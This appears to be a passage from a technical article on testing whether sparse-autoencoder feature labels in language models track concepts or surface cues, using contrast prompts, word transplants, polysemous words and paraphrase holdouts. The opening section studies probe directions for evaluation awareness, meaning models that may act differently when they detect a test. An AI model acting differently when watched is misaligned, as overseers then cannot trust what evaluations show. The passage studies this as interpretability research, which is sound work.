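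### The choice of contrast prompt

Noël's main experiment shows how much a result can depend on the texts chosen for comparison. Researchers can find a direction for evaluation awareness by placing the same tasks under two prompts, one announcing a test and one describing ordinary use, and subtracting the average activations under one prompt from those under the other. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and paired them in all 36 ways, keeping the tasks the same. Noël scored each direction by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

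The table shows three of the 36 combinations for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same prompt announcing a monitored trial and differ only in the prompt for ordinary use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
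| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appear more aware of being tested with the agent prompt and less aware with the private-chat prompt. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two published studies had reported correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within the range that Noël produced by changing only the prompts.

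Four models are few for estimating a trend, so these correlations could have been noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the test questions into halves and calculated each combination's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller number of questions, so they depend largely on the prompts and not on the particular questions. Noël also found that one of the two published trends falls only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer. A study with a single pair of prompts can't establish the trend's direction, though the experiment does not show that the trend is false.

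More test questions would not solve this problem, because different prompts put the models in different orders. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine pairs of prompts, even if models differ as much as the published scores imply. Using several comparisons also makes sense for contrastive selection of features, although Noël did not test autoencoders. A researcher can build several sets of texts without the concept, rank the features against each set, and keep those that rank highly every time. Ferrando and colleagues similarly required their unknown-entity feature to work for players, films, cities and songs.

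### An autoencoder test on Gemma-3-1B

Nayan and colleagues also ran a small exploratory test with autoencoder features, using the chat version of Gemma-3-1B. No feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, so the probe did not match any single feature. They then looked for features whose average activations differed between evaluation and deployment texts. Two of the features that were more active on evaluation texts show why an average can mislead.

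| Text | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (evaluation) | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Test dialogues (evaluation) | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| User requests | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| User requests in formal prose | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Feature 547 had an average activation of 23.1 on evaluation texts and 15.9 on deployment texts, so contrastive selection would count it as an evaluation feature. But the evaluation average is the midpoint between 44.6 on the dialogues and 1.6 on the other evaluation texts. The feature is just as active on user requests in formal prose, and barely active on anything in benchmark format. It therefore seems to respond to free-form text, which conflicts with Nayan and colleagues' interpretation that it responds to the scaffolding of structured questions and answers.

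Feature 15800 responds mainly to genuine benchmark questions and barely responds to user requests in the same format, so it does not simply track format. The tokens most closely associated with it are words for "statement" in several languages. Exam questions that ask whether "Statement 1" and "Statement 2" are true could explain this pattern. If so, the feature tracks a convention of exam writing rather than the model's awareness of a test. Checking the feature on a political statement and on an exam question without the word "statement" would help to distinguish these explanations. Nayan and colleagues conclude that formatting explains most of the features that differed strongly, but their study is a pilot on one very small model.

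### Topic

Two requests with the same subject and nearly the same wording isolate the wrongdoing in an insider trade:

- Buy 2,000 shares of Norvane. The board will announce the merger tomorrow, and my sister chairs the board.
- Buy 2,000 shares of Norvane. The board announced the merger yesterday, and my sister chairs the board.

Only the person making the earlier trade uses secret information, so a feature labelled "unethical trading" that fires equally on both requests probably responds to the topic of trading. The researcher also needs examples of wrongdoing outside finance, such as "He saw the exam paper the night before and told only his friends what was on it." This sentence should activate a feature for the unfair use of secret information but not a feature for trading.

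Topic deserves a separate check because it influences many features at once. The matched-pair experiments also compared activations across all the features, using cosine similarity. In GPT-2 Small, groups of texts on the same topic but in different forms had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for groups on different topics. Gemma showed a smaller gap of 0.13. *A black box made less opaque part 2* describes this as grouping by meaning, but notes that topic is only a coarse proxy for meaning. "8-3" and "5x3" share a topic but have different answers, so the comparison can't show whether the features represent a text's subject or what the text says about it.

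If two sets of texts differ in topic, many features will separate them. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' insider-trading simulation, the features that best separated compliance from refusal had labels for securities regulation, trading and quantity fields. These labels describe the contents of a trading scenario, and none mentions a moral judgement.

Features for topic or format can separate refusals from compliant responses very well without representing ethics. A model that refuses will often explain the law, which should activate a feature for securities regulation. A model that complies may fill in an order with a number of shares, which should activate a feature for quantity fields. Both features would be responding to what the model has just written. If every response starts from the same prompt, the activations on that prompt are identical, so any difference must come from the response.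 If the prompts vary, their wording may cause the difference.

A better test would reverse the usual contents of the responses. The refusal could give a moral reason without mentioning the law or a quantity, as in "No. The people selling those shares don't know what you know." The compliant response could mention both, as in "This order complies with securities regulations, and I have bought 2,000 shares." If the features still separate refusals from compliance, they may track the decision. But the researcher would also need to test them on refusals made for other reasons, such as a lack of funds, before calling any of them an ethics feature.

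### Removing a confound by its label

When the training data isn't enough to separate a concept from a cue, a person may be able to separate them by reading feature labels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on short biographies to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession.

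SHIFT estimates how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's decisions. A researcher then inspects the most influential features and judges which are irrelevant to the task. For this classifier, a feature for academic research would be relevant, but one for female pronouns would not. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero. The researcher can also retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still set to zero.

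Marks and colleagues tested the result on biographies in which both professions included men and women. The original classifier predicted gender better than profession. Removing the features that the human judge had rejected greatly improved its accuracy on profession, and retraining brought that accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing random features made almost no difference. This is good evidence that many of the judge's decisions were accurate enough to be useful.

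The method's main advantage is that it needs no balanced training data, but this also makes it depend on correct labels. Suppose a feature labelled "hospital work" actually responds to the word "she" in biographies of nurses. The reviewer will keep it, and the classifier will continue to use gender. If a feature labelled "women" actually responds to midwifery, the reviewer will remove it, and the classifier will lose useful information about the profession.

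The reviewer can't detect either mistake from the confounded biographies, because every nurse in them is a woman. To detect them, the reviewer can test the features on two new sentences: "He worked nights on the cardiac ward" and "She lectured on medieval law." If the "hospital work" feature fires on the lecturer and not on the nurse, the reviewer should remove it as well.

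## Lexical transplants: adding the words without the concept

Writing control sentences by hand is slow, and the researcher has to guess which words might matter. In a lexical transplant, the researcher instead finds the words on which the feature is most active and inserts them into ordinary texts that lack the concept. This tests whether a feature with a semantic label fires on the words alone. Published studies usually call the method token injection.

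### Choosing the words

In their study of supposed reasoning features, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on each of them:

$$\bar{f}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{(x,j)\in I_t} f_i(x,j)$$

Here *I*ₜ is the set of places where token *t* occurs in the texts with the concept, and *f*ᵢ(*x*, *j*) is the activation of feature *i* at position *j* of text *x*. They used an average because a total would favour common words such as "the", and they required at least five occurrences because an average over one or two is unreliable. They ranked short phrases the same way, using pairs of adjacent tokens that occurred at least three times and triples that occurred at least twice.

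A word can rank high for a feature without causing it to activate. If a model usually writes "wait" as it starts to correct itself, a feature for self-correction will often be active on "wait". The transplant tests whether the word alone activates the feature by putting "wait" in text where nobody is correcting anything.

For some concepts, adding the words also adds the concept. A bus timetable with "hmm" in it is still a bus timetable, but a recipe that contains "she lied to him" now describes a lie, and "perhaps" at the start of a sentence makes the sentence express doubt. In such cases the researcher can insert the word as a quotation, or have someone read the altered texts and discard any that now express the concept.

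### Inserting the words

Suppose a feature labelled "reconsideration" is most active on "wait", "hmm" and "actually". The table shows several ways to transplant these words into an invented sentence.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Untouched | The bus to the coast leaves at nine and stops twice. |
| Prepended | wait hmm actually The bus to the coast leaves at nine and stops twice. |
| Interspersed | The bus wait to the coast hmm leaves at nine actually and stops twice. |
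| Replacing other words | The bus wait the coast hmm at nine actually stops twice. |
| With local context | The bus to the coast but wait leaves at nine and stops twice. |
| Unrelated words | The bus lamp to the coast ouch leaves at nine mainly and stops twice. |

Prepending the transplanted words leaves the original sentence whole, but "wait hmm actually" at the start can read like a second thought about something said earlier. Interspersing them makes that reading less likely, though it breaks up the grammar. Replacing existing words keeps the length constant, which matters if longer texts tend to activate the feature more, but it removes words that may themselves have affected the activation.

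Inserting single words is the simplest test, but it will miss a feature that needs two or three words in order, such as "let me check". Researchers can also insert a word with its local context, meaning the words that usually come before it, as in "but wait". This helps when a feature responds to the word only in those surroundings. But the more context they add, the more likely they are to add the concept too.

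The version with unrelated words shows how much of the effect comes from disrupting the sentence. The unrelated words should be about as common in ordinary text as the cue words and go in the same positions. Suppose a feature's average activation is 2 on the untouched texts, 7 with the cue words and 6 with the unrelated words. Disruption then accounts for four of the five units of increase, but a researcher who compared only the untouched and transplanted texts would attribute all five to the cue.

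Each version should start from the same texts, so that the researcher can compare the versions text by text. Recording where the feature fires also helps. A feature for the word "wait" should fire on the inserted "wait", while activity that begins several words later may be responding to the broken grammar.

### The injection experiments

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on three models: the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 3, at three layers each, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at one layer. They took reasoning texts from s1K-1.1, which contains solutions to hard mathematics problems, and from General Inquiry, which covers a wider range of questions. The texts without reasoning came from the Pile, a large collection of general English text. They tested each of the seven combinations of model and layer with both reasoning collections, which gave 14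 configurations. Appendices add six configurations with other models and two with other ways of ranking features, for a total of 22.

In each configuration they selected the top 100 features by Cohen's *d*, then compared 500 untouched passages from the Pile with 500 that contained transplanted words. They tried eight methods on each feature, including every method in the table above except unrelated words. The methods that used single words inserted three tokens into each 64-token passage, or 4.7% of its length. They then computed Cohen's *d* between the untouched and altered passages and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect.

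| Class | Effect of transplant (*d*) | Range over 14 configurations | Share of all 1,400 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23% to 66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6% to 16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14% to 25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | 10% to 55% | 26% |

Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly to a few transplanted words. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but it fits only the main 14. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%.

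The share of features with a large effect varied widely by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 26% and 37% on the two collections. In the two Gemma 2 models, it was between 1% and 8%, and the average effect was below 0.3. Contrastive selection therefore doesn't always pick features with large lexical effects. The effects depend on the language model, the autoencoder or both, but Ma and colleagues' design doesn't separate the two, because the autoencoders changed along with the models.

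The ranking method mattered less. In the same configuration, 90% of the features selected by Cohen's *d* responded to transplants, compared with 95% of those selected by how well they separated the two groups of texts and 96% of those selected by how much more often they fired on reasoning. The three rankings selected many of the same features.

The top-ranked features depended heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. For each layer of the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. That is far more than the one or so expected by chance among 16,384 features, but a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly for both. Most of the candidates seem to reflect something specific to one collection of texts.

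### Weighing the injection results

Chance explains very little of the result, even though only the strongest of the eight methods counts. With 500 passages in each group, random variation would produce an effect of 0.2 or more roughly once in 1,000 tries, so it would do so in less than 1% of sets of eight tries. Under this rule, "token-driven" means that at least one method of insertion had a large effect, and the other seven may have had none. In the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues give a breakdown, prepending was the most effective method for 69.7% of features.

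Including small effects matters more. If activations followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage scores higher than a random untouched one 56% of the time, where 50% means no effect. At a *d* of 0.8, the figure would be 71%. A true feature for reasoning might well show a small effect, since "therefore" is some evidence of reasoning. Without the small effects, the share of features that responded falls from 74% to 56% overall, and ranges from 29% to 75% across the main configurations.

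Effect sizes also don't show whether the transplanted words activate a feature as strongly as reasoning does. In layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, on the mathematics texts, transplanting the words raised the average activation across features from 416.5 to 549.8, compared with 558.3 on real reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity, but a few very active features dominate these averages. The median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text. For a typical feature in this configuration, the words probably produced part of the activation, and something else in the reasoning texts produced the rest.

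The paper reports no comparison with unrelated words, either in the main text or in the appendices. The measured effects therefore include any disruption from adding three stray tokens to a passage, and prepending, the most effective method, puts those tokens where they are most conspicuous. Disruption seems unlikely to explain effects above 0.8 in hundreds of features, because the same procedure produced mostly small effects in the Gemma 2 models. But it could explain many of the small effects.

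The candidate features may have been a poor sample. According to the appendices, the texts were truncated to 64 tokens. If these were the first 64 tokens of each solution, many texts would have ended soon after the writer restated the question and announced a plan. Contrastive selection would then have favoured features for phrases such as "I need to figure out" over features for later reasoning.

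### Counterexamples from a language model

A feature that does not respond to transplanted words may still respond to a longer phrase, a grammatical pattern or a style. Ma and colleagues tested this on the context-dependent features by having Gemini 3 Pro try to break the link between each feature and reasoning. They tested 248 of the 364 such features in the main configurations, taking at most 20 from each.

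Gemini received a feature's top tokens, several reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and its activation at each token. It proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote two sets of texts. The first set contained the suspected pattern without reasoning and was meant to activate the feature, which would be a false positive. The second set reworded the activating texts and was meant to keep the reasoning without activating the feature, which would be a false negative.

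A false positive, a text without reasoning, counted as a success if it activated the feature above 50% of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A false negative, a reworded reasoning text, counted if it kept the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had at least three successes of each kind. It then judged from all the evidence whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

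None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini rated 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of the 126 features tested in the additional configurations passed either, although some of those were probably repeats from the main set.

The published examples come from a single configuration and include some convincing failures. Feature 4010 was active on text working out how many stamps Lily had left, but according to Gemini, it was just as active on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table." It was inactive on "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step", which still describes the arithmetic. Gemini's conclusion was that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to".

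This example also shows why "context-dependent" is a misleading name for the features that survived the transplants. The feature is lexical, but the injection test missed it because the test used ranked phrases of at most three tokens, and "First, I need to" is longer.

Long phrases may also explain an odd pattern in the appendices. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens. In six of the seven combinations of model and layer, the collection with the higher average share had the smaller average transplant effect, although one would expect features with a high share to respond most to transplants. A feature that fires only on the "I" in "First, I need to" would fit this pattern, because nearly all its activation falls on one word, but that word doesn't activate it without the rest of the phrase.

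Other counterexamples are weaker. In one text that was supposed to contain no reasoning, the narrator needs to check whether the car's tyres are properly inflated and looks for the recommended pressure on the door. That is a small piece of practical reasoning, so a reasoning feature should activate on it. Some of the rewordings have the opposite fault. One states only that surrounding information helps AI systems to interpret what a user means. This is a conclusion without any reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it. Both texts would pass the success thresholds, which are based only on activation. Having people sort the texts by whether they contain reasoning, before looking at the activations, would remove such cases.

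Three successes of each kind also don't give an error rate. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind, so a feature that failed on only 6% of them would on average produce three failures and could be rejected. Most features failed much faster. An appendix lists the number of rounds for 153 features, with no explanation of why the count isn't 248. Only three of them reached the limit of ten rounds, while 115 finished within two, which means that at least three of ten candidates of each kind had succeeded. Those 115 features were clearly easy to fool, but the texts that fooled them were written for that purpose by a capable model that had studied their activations. The experiment doesn't measure how often the features would misfire on ordinary text.

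### A positive control

Because the test rejected every reasoning feature, it should also be run on a positive control, meaning a feature already known to track a meaning, with the same transplants and the same ten rounds with Gemini. Ma and colleagues report no such control in the paper or its appendices. If the control passed, the failure of every reasoning feature would be much more informative. If Gemini found three false positives and three false negatives for it too, the procedure would reject good features along with bad ones.

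A suitable feature does not have to be related to reasoning. It could be one that has passed a crossed design for another concept, as the "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did on a small scale. Claude's autoencoders are not public, so an outside researcher would have to find an equivalent feature in an open model.

Some autoencoder features may now track reasoning itself rather than the words that often accompany it. Partly in response to Ma and colleagues' results, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on the average activation over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. They illustrate the problem with two sentences: "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without using the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which uses "wait" only to ask someone to stay put. After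 they removed reasoning cues from the test texts, one of their designs still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected less than 5%.

The comparison used the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the same training text for all the autoencoders, so it suggests that the model's activations contain information about backtracking and that the usual kind of autoencoder fails to isolate it. Before anyone uses a feature from this design as a positive control, it should also pass the opposite test by not activating on texts like the one about the entrance. Even then, it would miss about a third of the cases.

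Ma and colleagues are similarly cautious. They allow that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, and that a single feature may respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. They present the work as guidance on what contrastive selection can establish, not as proof that sparse autoencoders can't represent reasoning.

### Keeping the word and changing its sense

Transplanting words into a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical. Another test avoids this by using the same word with different meanings. "He told a lie about the keys" and "The keys lie on the table" both contain "lie", but only the first involves deception. A feature that fires on both responds to the spelling. A feature that fires only on the first distinguishes the two meanings, but it may still represent that sense of "lie" rather than deception in general.

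Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word from the Word-in-Context collection. In half of the pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half the sense differs, as when one sentence is about astronauts walking in outer space. They put each sentence and its target word into a fixed template and recorded which feature was most active on the word. Ideally, the two sentences in a pair would have the same most active feature when the word's sense is the same, and different ones when it differs.

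They applied the test to three publicly available autoencoders. The table shows their results, converted to the share of pairs in which the most active feature stayed the same.

| Autoencoder | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, changing the sense of the word had almost no effect on which feature ranked highest. GPT-2's autoencoder did better, but it still kept the same top feature in most of the pairs where the sense had changed. Researchers need both columns to judge the results, because an autoencoder that picked its top feature at random would almost never pick the same one twice. It would look perfect on the pairs with different senses and fail on nearly all the pairs with the same sense. Minegishi and colleagues make this point and recommend measures that combine the two.

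The autoencoders may still have features for separate senses despite these figures, because the test uses only the most active feature. A feature for the word "space" could outrank a weaker one for outer space that is active at the same time. The team acknowledges that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. In autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 small, they also found cases where the top feature matched the word's sense. When "space" appeared in a context about astronauts, the top feature promoted tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", and when it meant the gap between teeth, the top feature promoted "Layout" and "vacated".

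In GPT-2 small, the layer also made a difference: the top feature distinguished a word's different senses more often from about the sixth of the 12 layers onwards. A word's intended sense depends on the words around it, and early layers have incorporated little of that context. A researcher who finds a feature that follows spelling in an early layer should therefore check later layers before concluding that the model has no feature for the concept.

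To test a single feature, the researcher should record its activation on both uses of the word, whether or not the feature ranks highest. The method only works for cues with more than one sense, such as "wait", "lie" and "may", and not for cues like "hmm" and "therefore".

### What each outcome supports

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cue words activate the feature, unrelated words do not | The cue is sufficient in texts of this kind | The feature also responds to the concept without the cue |
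| Cue words and unrelated words both activate it | The feature responds to disrupted text | The cue has a smaller effect of its own |
| Neither activates it | These words are not sufficient in this form | The feature follows a longer phrase, a grammatical pattern or a style |
| The cue activates it in another sense | The feature responds to the word's form | The feature also responds to the concept in other words |
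| The cue does not activate it in another sense | The feature depends on the sense or the surrounding words | The feature tracks one word in one sense |

If a feature fires on "perhaps" in a bus timetable, "uncertainty" is an incomplete label for it. The label "the word 'perhaps'" may be incomplete too, because the feature may also fire on sentences like "I have no idea which of these keys opens the shed." The transplant can't rule this out, since none of the transplanted texts contains uncertainty without the word.

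This limits what the injection experiments show about most of the features they tested. Ma and colleagues conclude that superficial lexical patterns drive most of the candidates, but they ran the counterexample test only on features that had not responded to transplants. For the other 1,036 of the 1,400 feature tests in the main configurations, the published results show that adding a few words was enough to raise activation, often by a large amount, but not whether those features would also have fired on reasoning that avoids the words.

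A sufficient cue matters more the more often it appears without the concept. Suppose an auditor uses a feature to search 1,000 conversations, 50 of which contain the concept, and the feature fires on all 50 as well as on every conversation with the cue. If the cue occurs without the concept in 10 conversations, 50 of the 60 conversations the feature flags are correct, but if that happens in 400, only 50 of 450 are. The transplant result would be the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs to count how often the cue occurs without the concept in the conversations being searched.

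## Paraphrase holdouts: keeping the concept and changing the words

To test whether a feature also responds to a concept expressed in other words, a researcher rewords texts that contain the concept and measures the miss rate, which is the share of reworded texts on which the feature stays off. This is the reverse of a lexical transplant, which keeps the words and removes the concept. The rewordings form a paraphrase holdout if the researcher keeps both them and the original texts out of feature selection and labelling.

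A holdout should estimate how often the feature misses ordinary rewordings, so whoever writes the rewordings should not see the feature's activations. Gemini did see them in Ma and colleagues' counterexample test, but that test aimed to make each feature fail.

### Setting texts aside

The researcher collects texts that express the concept, splits them into two parts, and only then ranks features on one part and rewords the other. Rewording before splitting can put versions of the same text in both parts. For example, the selection texts might include "Perhaps the spare key is under the mat" and the holdout might include "I can't say whether the spare key is under the mat." A feature for household objects, selected by accident, would then pass the test because both sentences mention a key and a mat.

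Dividing the texts by sentence may not be enough either, because two sentences from one news article share a subject and a writer, and two from one template share a structure. Assigning whole articles, authors or templates to one part or the other is safer.

Results often shrink on new source texts. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed how they trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 so that rarely active features would be more stable under paraphrase. The share of paraphrases on which these features stayed active rose by 12.3 percentage points on the collection they used to choose the settings, and by 8.8 points on paraphrases of 856 source texts they had not used for this. The new texts were also harder for the unmodified autoencoder, so the choice of settings may explain only part of the difference.

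### Rewording and checking

A general instruction to paraphrase may leave the suspected cue in place. For the Serbian study described earlier, Karne told Claude Opus 4.6 to keep hedged claims hedged and never to turn "may" into "will". This protects the meaning, but the easiest way to comply is to keep "may". To test an uncertainty feature, the researcher should also list hedge words that the paraphrase must avoid. "The bridge may close on Friday" could then become "Nobody knows yet whether the bridge will close on Friday."

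An automatic check is not enough to ensure that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Karne kept only paraphrases that scored at least 0.80 on LaBSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, then recruited two native speakers each of English, Russian and Serbian. They judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and read naturally, and corrected any that failed. They corrected 12 of the 300 English paraphrases, 28 of the Russian and 88 of the Serbian. Of the 88 Serbian paraphrases, 74 had the wrong meaning, although all had passed the similarity filter. Some of these were probably borderline, since the two Serbian speakers agreed on only 77% of the paraphrases that both judged.

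If a quarter of the rewordings lose the concept, a perfect feature will appear to miss a quarter of the texts. The people checking whether each rewording keeps the meaning should therefore also judge whether the concept is present. These judgments can differ. For example, changing "Friday" to "Saturday" in the sentence about the bridge alters its meaning but not the uncertainty it expresses.

### What to compare the miss rate with

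For feature *i* and a set of texts *T*, the miss rate is

$$\mathrm{MR}_i(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(s) = 0\right]$$

Here *f*ᵢ(*s*) is the feature's highest activation in text *s*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the feature stays off and 0 if it fires. The researcher needs the miss rate for the held-out originals, their rewordings, and unrelated texts of the same length. The table gives invented miss rates for three features that someone might label "uncertainty".

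| Held-out texts | Feature for uncertainty | Feature for "perhaps" and similar words | Feature that fires on almost anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Rewordings without hedge words | 20% | 90% | 6% |
| Unrelated texts | 96% | 97% | 7% |

The originals show how often the feature misses the concept before anyone changes the wording. Without the unrelated texts, the feature that fires on almost anything would look like the best of the three.

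Length matters because a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 18% of 20-token texts and 45% of 60-token texts. If the rewordings were 60 tokens long and the unrelated texts 20, that difference alone could look like a response to the concept. Matching word counts is not always enough. In Karne's data, English sentences averaged 26 tokens and their Serbian Cyrillic translations averaged 45, although both had about the same number of words.

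Some studies count only the rewordings of texts that activated the feature. This focuses on what rewording changes, but it can make an unreliable feature look sensitive to wording. Suppose a feature fires on a random half of all texts with the concept. It will miss half of the rewordings of texts that activated it, even though the wording doesn't cause the misses. To detect this, the researcher can also count how often the feature misses the original and fires on the rewording. If this happens as often as the reverse, rewording has not made the feature less likely to fire.

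### English, Russian and two Serbian alphabets

Karne took the 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Roughly equal numbers came from news, educational and travel writing. Each sentence differed in length from the unrelated sentence paired with it by at most three words. Karne recorded which features were active on the last token of each text, at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, and compared the sets using Jaccard similarity. The table gives the averages across layers. Its last column converts them to the share of features the two texts have in common, assuming that both activate the same number.

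| What differs between the texts | Jaccard similarity | Features in common |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording (English original and paraphrase) | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English original and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including meaning (English original and unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 | 23% |

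The similarity between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne concludes that many features encode abstract meaning that survives a complete change of form. The comparison does rule out shared words as the main explanation. But a translation shares the original's topic as well as its meaning, while an unrelated sentence usually shares neither, so topic features could account for much of the overlap. Comparing each sentence with one on the same topic that makes a different claim would help separate topic from meaning.

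The table gives the percentage of cases in which the content-labelled features Karne tested did not fire on another version of a sentence after firing on its English original and Russian paraphrase. It covers the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels.

| Layer | Reworded English | Reworded Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
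| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The Serbian rate is four times the rate for reworded English only at layer 53, where it averages 30.1% across the two alphabets. At that layer it is also about double the rate for reworded Russian. At layer 16, it is 1.4 times the English rate. The features did not fire on 77% to 96% of the unrelated sentences, depending on the layer and language, so they responded to something in the sentences' content. They were less selective at layer 16, where they fired on about a fifth of the unrelated sentences.

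Paraphrasing the Serbian sentences changed the miss rates by only one to three points, so the misses depend more on language and alphabet than on word choice. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but Karne did not vary the training data. Another feature may also fire in place of the missing one, as in absorption, but Karne did not examine which other features fired.

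The published rates may overstate how often the features failed to fire anywhere in a sentence, because Karne recorded activity only on the last token. A feature that fired in the middle of a Serbian sentence but not on its last token would count as a miss.

### Misses where the concept was absent

Karne also checked by hand 60 cases in which a feature had missed a Serbian sentence. The label at least partly fit the feature's top-activating texts in 92% of these cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. Karne was the only judge and could see the layer and the alphabet, so these percentages need confirmation from people who can't see either.

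Two of the published examples illustrate the difference. A feature labelled "musical instruments" did not fire on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about how to move a bow when playing, which is a real miss because the sentence is about playing an instrument. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" did not fire on another Serbian Cyrillic sentence, about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear. That seems correct for the label, but the feature surprisingly fired on the English and Russian versions.

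The published miss rate therefore combines two kinds of labelling error. Some features fail to detect the concept in Serbian, while others respond in English and Russian to something the label doesn't mention. Translating the label's top-activating texts would help only with the first kind. Anyone who calculates a miss rate should first check that the original text contains the concept, rather than infer this from the feature's activity.

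A label that has passed tests in only some languages should list those languages, as in "Olympic athletes (tested in English and Russian)". The feature with that label did not activate on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired skier.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Tian and colleagues measured a feature's misses without first deciding what its concept was. For each feature, they took 15 activating passages from 2 million tokens of text, made up of the ten strongest and a weighted sample of five others. Each passage consisted of the active token and up to ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these passages in a single response. The share of new texts that activate the feature is its sensitivity, and one minus the sensitivity is its miss rate on similar texts.

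Leaving the label out of the prompt helps distinguish a bad feature from a good feature with a bad label. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added machine-written labels to the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the features. They attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

The blinded check of the new texts covered 102 texts. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature. The controls were 24 real activating passages and 16 texts generated for other features. The judges rated 96% of the real passages "indistinguishable" from the examples or "closely related" to them, and rated all 16 texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". The sample is small, though, and at least one of the study's authors helped judge the texts.

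High sensitivity is weaker evidence for a semantic label than a low miss rate on a paraphrase holdout. If a feature detects only the word "perhaps", all 15 passages will contain that word, and so will most texts that a language model writes to resemble them. The feature will score close to 1 whether its label is "uncertainty" or "the word 'perhaps'". Tian and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 mini rarely copied long sequences from the passages, but a single repeated word is enough to preserve a lexical cue. A researcher could adapt the method by forbidding the suspected words in the new texts, then having people confirm that the concept is still there.

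A high labelling score also does little to rule out low sensitivity. The correlation between labelling score and sensitivity was only 0.24 across 2,061 features of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features. Sensitivity was generally high but lower in wide autoencoders, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded many of the sampled features from these averages, about half in the narrower autoencoders and 79% in the widest.

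### Personality features on reworded texts

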